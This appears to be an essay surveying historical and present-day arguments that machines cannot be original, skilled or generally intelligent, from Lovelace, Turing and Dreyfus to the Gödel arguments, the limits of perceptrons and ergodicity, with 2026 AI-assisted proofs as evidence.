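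Lovelace's remark is much closer to a description of what the Analytical Engine was known to do than to a claim that machines can never be original. People often repeat it as the claim that a machine can do only what we tell it to do, but Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" is not in her sentence. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing one machine on the evidence she had, and had not ruled out others. She was trying to prevent exaggerated ideas of the Engine, and elsewhere in the notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music.

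Some later critics argued that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not worked out carefully what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to new numbers from its earlier ones.

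Surprise is a poor test of originality. In the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue baffled Garry Kasparov with a sacrifice that looked like human desperation or ingenuity. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that one of the computer's engineers later attributed it to a glitch in which the program failed to settle on a best move and picked one at random. A better example of originality is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in ten thousand, and it turned out to be very strong. AlphaGo chose it because its search and training favoured it, not by accident.

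In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet from felt emotion and "know that it had written it". He thought no mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse", although one could easily be built to signal grief. Turing answered with an imaginary oral examination. The examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep giving such answers "an easy contrivance".

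Chatbots can now defend their choice of words in this way, and nobody would call them easy contrivances. That doesn't settle whether they feel anything. Turing argued that if we demanded certainty about feelings, we could not credit other people with thought either, and that we normally follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". But a chatbot has learnt from an enormous number of human descriptions of feeling, so when it says it is sad, that is weaker evidence of sadness than when a person says so.

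### Turing's list of things machines would never do

Turing also collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X were being kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly, having initiative or a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with the machine, learning from experience, using words properly, being the subject of its own thought, behaving in as many different ways as a person, and doing something really new.

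People usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes a 1948 version of this explanation, in which Turing blamed the "very limited character of the machinery" in use until about 1940.

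This is a plausible account of why people held the belief, but it does not show that the belief was false. Someone who had watched a thousand perpetual-motion machines fail and concluded that none would ever work would also be generalising from a sample, and would be right. Turing did show that the sample was bad, because it included almost no computers. That removes the evidence for "never" but leaves the question open. It also does not answer anyone who argues for the belief on other grounds. Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, which may be why he dealt with most of the list so briskly.

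Machines have now done several of the things on Turing's list of what people said they could never do. Programs have learnt from experience by playing Go against themselves, and language models use words properly by any ordinary standard. AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which surely counts as doing something new. People have fallen in love with chatbots. Many machines are beautiful, if yachts count as machines. Turing expected that a machine would have to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass as a person, but language models sometimes make genuine ones.

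Other items are disputed, mostly because people disagree about what would count. AI agents can be resourceful in finding ways round an obstacle, but someone who thinks initiative means choosing one's own goals may not be impressed when a person has set the task. Chatbots make jokes, some of them funny, and give sensible moral advice, although a clever user can sometimes talk them out of it. No machine yet behaves in as many different ways as a person does. Turing said this criticism amounted to saying that a machine lacked storage, but more storage does not by itself make behaviour more varied. A modern computer has vastly more storage than the one in Manchester, but its behaviour would be no more varied if it ran only Turing's number program.

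The remaining items are largely about inner nature. A machine can behave kindly or say that it is in love, but Jefferson would have asked whether it felt anything. Turing granted that the inability to enjoy strawberries and cream might seem frivolous, and thought it mattered mainly because it made friendship between people and machines harder. Being the subject of one's own thought can refer to behavior or to inner nature. In the limited sense Turing proposed, a program that helps to write or improve its own instructions already qualifies. If the phrase means being conscious of oneself, such a program does not settle whether a machine can do it.

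### Dreyfus's case against explicit rules

Turing considered one argument that was more than a generalisation. According to this argument, people cannot be machines because nobody can write a rule for every situation, even at a traffic light, where red and green might come on together. Turing agreed that nobody could write such a set of rules, but he distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People might lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be machines of some kind.

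Hubert Dreyfus built a much fuller case on the same difficulty. Brey (2001) says that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess its AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all succeeded quickly with simple cases, and then progress had slowed or stopped. He suspected that people think in a different way, which lets them avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs.

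One of Dreyfus's examples is a chess player who remarks that an opponent's rook is undefended and then works out how to attack it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out", and it resembles what a program does. But a player considers fewer than a hundred positions when choosing a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He believed the player had dimly noticed cues from all over the board, which made the area around the rook look interesting.

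Outside games, the problem is deciding what is relevant. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, jockey and past results. Occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that examines every such fact will never finish, but if it skips some, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. A second program could select the relevant facts, but it would need its own way of telling which facts are relevant, and so on without end unless a programmer steps in.

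Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, gave a good reply to the horse example in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people also leave things out and sometimes lose their money, so if a machine has to consider everything that might matter, Dreyfus was asking it for superhuman intelligence. Papert was less fair about the underlying difficulty, which is that people often notice the fact that matters without going through a list, and in 1965 nobody knew how to make a program do so.

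Dreyfus quoted Descartes's argument about needing a separate arrangement for each action, but unlike Descartes, he conceded that a digital computer could in principle reproduce the brain's behaviour. If the brain obeys physics and chemistry, the computer could do this by solving the equations that describe it. He set this possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Strictly, then, he did not argue that no digital computer could ever be intelligent, however much time it had, but he did conclude that important progress in language, everyday problems and complex games such as chess would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

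### The chess game of 1967

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus reported that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". *MacHack Attack*, a later account of the episode, attributes to him the stronger claim that no program could beat a ten-year-old.

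In 1967 Dreyfus played MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess beneath it. According to Papert, who says he arranged the match, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. The sentence is in the present tense, and it may have been true when he wrote it. But he had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do, so a better program did count against him. MacHack played only at the level of a modest club player, with a tournament rating of about 1,500 by the end of the year. In 1972 Dreyfus thought that it had stopped improving and that one should expect this from a digital computer, but that prediction failed.

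Papert's more important charge was that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, in a theory that "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position. At that average, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, requires examining 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. A computer that checked a thousand sequences a second would need more than eight days. Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, would need less than four seconds. Looking eight moves ahead would still take it nearly an hour, but real programs save time by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move.

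Deep Blue beat Kasparov mostly by counting out possible moves, helped by a grandmaster's advice on how to judge positions. So Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but he was wrong about what it takes to play it well. Simon was wrong too, since the ten years he predicted turned out to be forty. Dreyfus did better when he suggested that a player who picked out the interesting parts of the board and left the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". In 1998, according to Distillations, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help.

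### Skills that nobody wrote down

Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules held up much better outside chess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program MYCIN applied rules taken from interviews with doctors and diagnosed bacterial blood infections almost as well as an expert, but it could do nothing else. Researchers confined such programs to narrow subjects because computers lacked common sense.

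Attempts to give machines common sense went badly, as *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) described. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could obey typed orders about a small world of toy blocks, and researchers hoped to enlarge and join such worlds until they covered ordinary life. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had hoped that common sense was a matter of cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts. By the Dreyfuses' account, theoretical work had been stuck for a decade. Winograd had lost faith and was teaching Martin Heidegger's philosophy in his computer science course.

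Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought common sense might be a skill with no underlying theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may just learn how typical cases behave. On this view, a network that learns from examples had a better chance of acquiring common sense than a program supplied with facts. Frank Rosenblatt had built such networks in the 1950s, and researchers were returning to them when the brothers wrote.

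Trained networks have since acquired many skills that nobody managed to write as rules, including recognising faces, translating and answering questions about everyday situations. In a 1967 article, Dreyfus doubted that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play table tennis, and Papert made fun of the article. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm, trained largely in simulation, had won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player.

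All these networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus had good reason to think that nobody could write down the rules of a skill, but his 1965 argument went wrong because training a network does not require anyone to. In Turing's terms, the network follows exact laws of behaviour, which are simple arithmetic, but nobody has given it rules of conduct. Dreyfus had mentioned an early program, by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, that generated and adjusted its own tests for recognising patterns. He granted that it partly solved the problem, but still classed it as rigid brute-force enumeration.

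A calculation led Turing to the idea of training a machine. He thought a conversation program might need about a billion digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to finish. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that neural networks might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". A network has to generalise from examples to new cases, and many generalisations fit the same examples. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16 or 14, depending on whether the numbers double or the gaps between them grow by two. People share a sense of which answer is reasonable. The brothers suggested that a network might share it only if it had human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Language models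 now respond reasonably to a huge range of requests without any of these, so the suggestion looks too strong. However, the models learnt from text by people who have bodies and needs, and may have picked up much of that shared sense from them.

### Deciding afterwards that it never took intelligence

When a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, some of them reclassify the task as one that doesn't, much as Johannes Müller did with urea. Turing met a version of this response in 1950. When he described how a machine might do one of the things on his list, people were unimpressed, because they thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion, because stripping away each ability we can explain mechanically may eventually leave nothing.

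Chess is the best-known case. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and do more than play chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

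In 1979 Hofstadter wrote that a program would have to struggle through life and feel it before it could compose like Chopin or Bach. He later heard a convincing imitation of a Chopin mazurka by a program that had no such experience, written by the composer David Cope. In 2001 he wrote that Chopin, music or the human mind might be shallower than he had thought, and he found all three possibilities distressing.

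In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Within days, the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie published "Why AlphaGo Is Not AI". He argued that real AI would have to deal with the physical and social world.

Programmers have quietly redefined programming as machines have taken over parts of it. In the 1950s, people called software that translated formulas into machine instructions "automatic programming", and IBM predicted in 1954 that its FORTRAN system would virtually eliminate coding. Programmers soon regarded this translation as routine work for a machine and kept the word "programming" for what they still did themselves. Now that language models write working programs from plain English descriptions, many programmers say that writing code was never the hard part.

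Critics sometimes change their standard for originality or skill when a machine gets close to meeting it. A critic is probably doing this if they cannot name any result that would change their mind, or if they object to a method only because it is mechanical.

But people can also learn from a machine's success that they had chosen a bad test. Hofstadter's specific prediction about chess was wrong because Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor proxy for general intelligence. Baillie's objection was also a fair description of AlphaGo, which could not hold a conversation or pick up a Go stone.

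The original claim about what machines can do is false on either reading. People who said no computer would ever beat the world chess champion were wrong, even if chess turns out to need little thought.

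## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the limits of perceptrons

Most people who said that machines could never be original or skilled were judging by the machines they had seen. Two other arguments start from mathematical proofs. One uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. The other used a proof about very simple neural networks to suggest that larger ones would not do much better. Both theorems are correct, but each argument also needed a premise that nobody had proved.

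### What Gödel and Turing proved

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules of proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "if A then B". A computer can check such a list without knowing what the statements mean. It can also generate every possible list in turn, so it will eventually find a proof of anything the system can prove.

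In his first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer can check, it leaves some statement of arithmetic neither proved nor disproved. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

In 1936 Turing published the halting theorem, that no program can determine for every program whether that program will stop. Any such checker would be wrong about a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the result.

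A similar trick leads to Gödel's theorem. Take a formal system F and write a program S that goes through F's proofs one by one, looking for a proof that S itself never stops. S stops if it finds one. (S can refer to its own text in much the way that von Neumann's machine copies its own description.)

Suppose F can prove that S never stops. Then S finds the proof and stops. But F can also prove that S stops, because a step-by-step record of the run proves it, so F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove that S never stops. S therefore searches forever, and "S never stops" is a true statement that F cannot prove. A slightly more complicated program gives a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove.

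### Lucas's argument

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas wrote that "Gödel's theorem seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", meaning that minds cannot be explained as machines.

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the theorems it can prove are those of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, there is a true statement that F cannot prove, such as "S never stops".
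3. A human being who examines F can see that this statement is true.
4. The human being can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, S never stops. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this too. To conclude that S never stops, the human being must also know that F is consistent, which the theorem does not show.

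People may well know that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a system that could prove everything a mathematician can might be as complicated as a brain, and a contradiction might appear only after trillions of steps. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms, and the second volume of his work was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in his axioms.

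Lucas replied that people are inconsistent only by mistake and correct themselves when they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. This is true of formal systems, but a machine does not have to behave like one. Turing had already made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems put no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if it made no pretence of infallibility.

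A machine that is allowed to change its answer can eventually give the correct answer to the halting problem for every program. It first answers "runs for ever" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops". This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because there is no general way to tell whether an answer of "runs for ever" is final. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each studied machines of this kind in 1965. A mathematician who believes a statement until somebody finds a counterexample is in a similar position.

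Turing also pointed out in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Someone who sees that S never stops can add that statement to F as a new axiom, but a machine can do the same, and the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own. People have a similar limit. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't show that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

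### Penrose's version

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). According to *The ascendancy of man* in Times Higher Education, he wrote *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) to deal with "misunderstandings" of the first book. The main argument in *Shadows of the Mind* is more careful than Lucas's.

1. Suppose that mathematicians reach their unassailable conclusions by following an algorithm F, and that they can know both that they follow F and that F is sound, meaning that it yields only truths.
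2. A sound system is consistent, so they can conclude that the program S for F never stops.
3. This is then one of their unassailable conclusions, so F must yield it.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot yield it.
5. So mathematicians do not follow an algorithm that they could know to be theirs and to be sound.
6. It is not credible that they follow one whose soundness they could never know.
7. So mathematical understanding is not a matter of following an algorithm.

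The argument holds through step 5, which shows that if people are machines, they cannot know both which machine they are and that this machine is always right. Gödel drew a similarly limited conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve. He believed the first, but did not think he had proved it.

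The argument then depends entirely on step 6, which Penrose defended in several ways. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but said they can recognise and correct them, so the argument should apply to what they would accept on reflection. He also asked how people could have acquired a sound algorithm that they could not understand. He thought natural selection could hardly have favoured a special procedure for advanced mathematics among people who needed to hunt and build shelters. A general ability to understand seemed to him a more natural product of evolution. He also argued that if engineers trained a robot to do mathematics, they would know the training procedure, so the robot's algorithm would not be unknowable.

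Penrose's arguments are better than his critics sometimes allow, and pointing out that people make mistakes does not answer all of them. But his evolutionary argument assumes that the algorithm behind mathematical ability has to be sound. Evolution could have produced a fallible general learner, and mathematicians could have become reliable by writing things down and checking one another's work.

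Language models are a good answer to the point about engineers. A model's developers have all its parameters and can keep a full record of its training, so they know exactly which algorithm it is. They still can't know that the algorithm is sound, because it isn't. Penrose could reply that the model's output after all corrections might be sound, but no one can tell that from the code either.

In the same book, Penrose gave another argument, which starts only from the supposition "I am F". The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the trouble comes from being certain of one's own soundness. Under fairly weak assumptions, any reasoner with that certainty falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a machine.

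### Open problems that AI has solved

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would imply very little about which problems machines can solve. It implies that for each machine there is a statement it cannot prove, but that statement, "S never stops", interests only logicians. A reader could still have concluded that important discoveries in mathematics depend on an insight that no algorithm has, and predicted that machines would do badly at problems that have defeated the best mathematicians for decades, but that prediction was wrong.

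In 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial wired to a set of on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds a fixed amount to the reading when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. One example, with four switches, is

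reading = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings. Here it is 0.25 for the fourth switch, 0.01 for the third and 0.02 for each of the others. The conjecture was that if the reading varies appreciably, some switch has an appreciable influence, however many switches there are. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a reading of this kind, with the input bits as switches. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate that chance by repeatedly looking at whichever bit is then most influential. So, for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer cannot succeed with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

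PSI's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and because other experts had gone through and understood it.

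On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as a claim about how many primes there are up to a number n. The count is very close to what one would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and the error is never much larger than √n. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, which is well within √n, or 1,000.

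Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude and contributed substantially himself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge recalls leading the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Consistent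 with that view, Anthropic reported in August that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, although it improved a related result. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture seems to have needed much less guidance.

The Riemann hypothesis has the same logical form as the statements in Gödel's argument. In 1984 the mathematician Guy Robin showed that it is true if and only if a certain inequality about divisors holds for every whole number above 5,040. A program could test these numbers one by one and stop at the first failure, so the hypothesis amounts to the claim that this program never stops. Gödel's theorem left open whether the usual axioms of mathematics could settle the hypothesis. They could, so a machine that generated every possible proof would eventually have found one that settled it. The theorem could not show whether any machine would find such a proof in a reasonable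 time.

### Whether the machine understood

Penrose's central claim is about understanding. In a University of Oxford interview, he said that a computer could never replicate the human mind, citing the mind's conscious aspects. In the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Roger Penrose's singular mind*, he worries "that people will believe machines actually understand things". The proofs of 2026 do not bear on this claim, because Lean would accept the same 17 million lines from a conscious mathematician, from Claude or from a program that tried every possible proof blindly. An accepted proof is evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether its finder understood it.

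But Penrose also used performance as evidence of understanding. He cited chess positions in which people can see from a general argument that the game is a draw, while computers calculate and go wrong. Anyone who counts those failures against machines should also count the proofs in their favour. Penrose could say that the understanding behind the Riemann proof was Alpöge's, or belonged to the mathematicians whose work Claude had learnt from. That reply is less convincing for a proof that PSI's system completed within three days.

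De Toffoli and Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, a person could prove a new theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true. A formal proof can now exist before anyone has grasped those ideas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof comes to about 60,000 pages when written out as ordinary mathematics. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to extract the ideas. But "empty" seems too harsh, since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, and experts were explaining the Aaronson-Ambainis proof to one another within days of its announcement.

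### What a single threshold unit cannot do

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simple networks that Frank Rosenblatt had built. The basic component is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With inputs x and y, weights a and b, and threshold t, it fires if ax + by ≥ t.

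No choice of weights and threshold lets a single unit compute exclusive-or, which means firing when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

- it stays off when both inputs are 0, so 0 < t
- it fires when only x is 1, so a ≥ t
- it fires when only y is 1, so b ≥ t
- it stays off when both inputs are 1, so a + b < t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is greater than t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition.

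Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. The first, h₁, fires if x + y is at least 1. The second, h₂, fires if x + y is at least 2. The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Minsky and Papert proved theorems, which still stand, about devices in which many detectors each cover part of a picture and send their results to one threshold unit. Such a device cannot determine whether the number of dark points is odd unless at least one detector covers the whole picture. To determine whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more and more points as the picture grows.

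Minsky and Papert also knew that networks with more layers could compute such things, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can carry out any logical operation. The difficulty was in training them. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights, and it always succeeds if suitable weights exist. But it can't be applied directly to h₁ and h₂, because the training examples don't include the right answers for those units. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the virtues of the single-layer device would carry over to many layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

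Their judgment was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the units between a network's input and output. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nobody has proved that the method always finds good weights, but it usually works well enough, and developers train today's language models in essentially the same way.

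A year before *Perceptrons* appeared, Papert accused Hubert Dreyfus of concluding from the failure of one method that no method could work. Papert made a similar mistake in the book when he guessed that extra layers would not help, although he and Minsky called this a guess and invited others to test it. Readers who remembered the theorems but forgot that the claim about layers was a guess could easily have believed that mathematics had ruled out neural networks.

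### What the theorems do forbid

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty limits that bear on AI and sort them into five kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rice's theorem | A program that decides, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property |
| Indistinguishability | Unidentifiability | Recovering a system's inner structure when several structures would produce the same data |
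| Induction | "No free lunch" theorems | A learning method that beats the others on average over all possible problems |
| Trade-offs | Arrow's theorem | A voting rule that meets several reasonable conditions at once |
| Intractability | "No-flattening" theorems | Replacing certain deep networks with shallow ones without a great loss of efficiency |

Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries on the list as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The no-flattening theorems, however, prove that extra layers sometimes help a great deal, contrary to Minsky and Papert's guess.

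Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a proof that they can never accept a false one. That proof assumes set theory. Some assumption from outside the checker's own system is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

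The no-free-lunch theorems likewise depend on averaging over every possible problem. Suppose that each of three objects is either red or blue, and a learner has seen the first two. If all eight ways of colouring the objects are equally likely, the third is red half the time whatever the first two were, so every method of guessing does equally well. In real problems, objects found together often resemble one another, and a method that exploits such patterns does better.

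AI has begun to prove limits of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the exact exponent for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. This means that for large n × n tables, the number of steps the fastest possible method needs grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that a machine could prove any lower bound above 2 on the exponent. He had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the best-known open problem in computer science.

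None of these theorems shows that machines cannot be intelligent. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable. Most of the limits also apply to people. A person guessing the colour of the third object does no better than a program, Arrow's theorem applies to human voters, and nobody has found a person who can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Some entries, such as the unpredictability of superhuman AI, are mainly limits on the people who want to control it. To show that machines will fall short of people, an argument must identify a limit that applies to machines but not to people. This requirement applies to recent arguments from the intractability of learning or from non-ergodic systems as much as to Lucas's.

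## Present-day arguments that general intelligence is mathematically out of reach

The AI entrepreneur Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith argue that no mathematical model can capture human intelligence. They presented part of the case in a 2021 article and extended it in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A second edition followed in 2025, and their October 2026 paper defends the thesis against critics. They start from ergodicity, a property of processes that they regard as the formal core of their case, and do not rely on Gödel's theorem as Lucas and Penrose did.

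### A gamble with two averages

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. For example, the average roll of a fair die will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls it 6,000 times or 6,000 people each roll it once.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so the typical growth factor is √0.9 a round, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

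The two averages soon differ widely. If many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

In machine learning theory, good results on past examples guarantee good results on future ones only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case remains as likely to turn up as before. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets in use will always differ from those in its training data. They conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate, and that general intelligence is therefore impossible for a machine.

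But a non-ergodic process need not be hard to learn. The rules of the gamble never change, so anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two factors, estimate the odds and calculate both averages. Or suppose a drawer contains two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it for ever. This process is non-ergodic, because the long-run share of heads is either 90 or 10 per cent in any one run but averages 50 per cent across all runs. Yet after twenty tosses an observer will almost certainly know which coin it is.

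Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. Their argument then depends on a lack of recurring patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Much of human life does recur. People greet one another, get hungry, and mostly use words they have used before.

Changing conditions also do not imply that general intelligence is impossible. Without a fixed distribution, a learner has no guarantee of success but may still succeed. Somebody who learnt to drive in Paris has no statistical guarantee of driving well in Rome, but usually manages because most of what matters is the same in both cities.

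### Replies about neural networks and physics

Some defenders of AI appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a neural network with enough units in a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network should be able to produce it.

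Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will ever find the right network. They are correct. One of the possible sets of lottery numbers will win next week, but knowing this does not help anyone pick it. Landgrebe and Smith add that the real world is not a bounded range, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a fixed function. The last point is weaker. A person who answers the same question differently on two days has had different experiences in between, and a fixed function can take those experiences as part of its input. A chatbot's reply likewise depends on the whole conversation so far.

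A second defence relies on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies.

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation would need the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as their surroundings. Nobody can obtain these.
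- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events. It would not predict an open environment.

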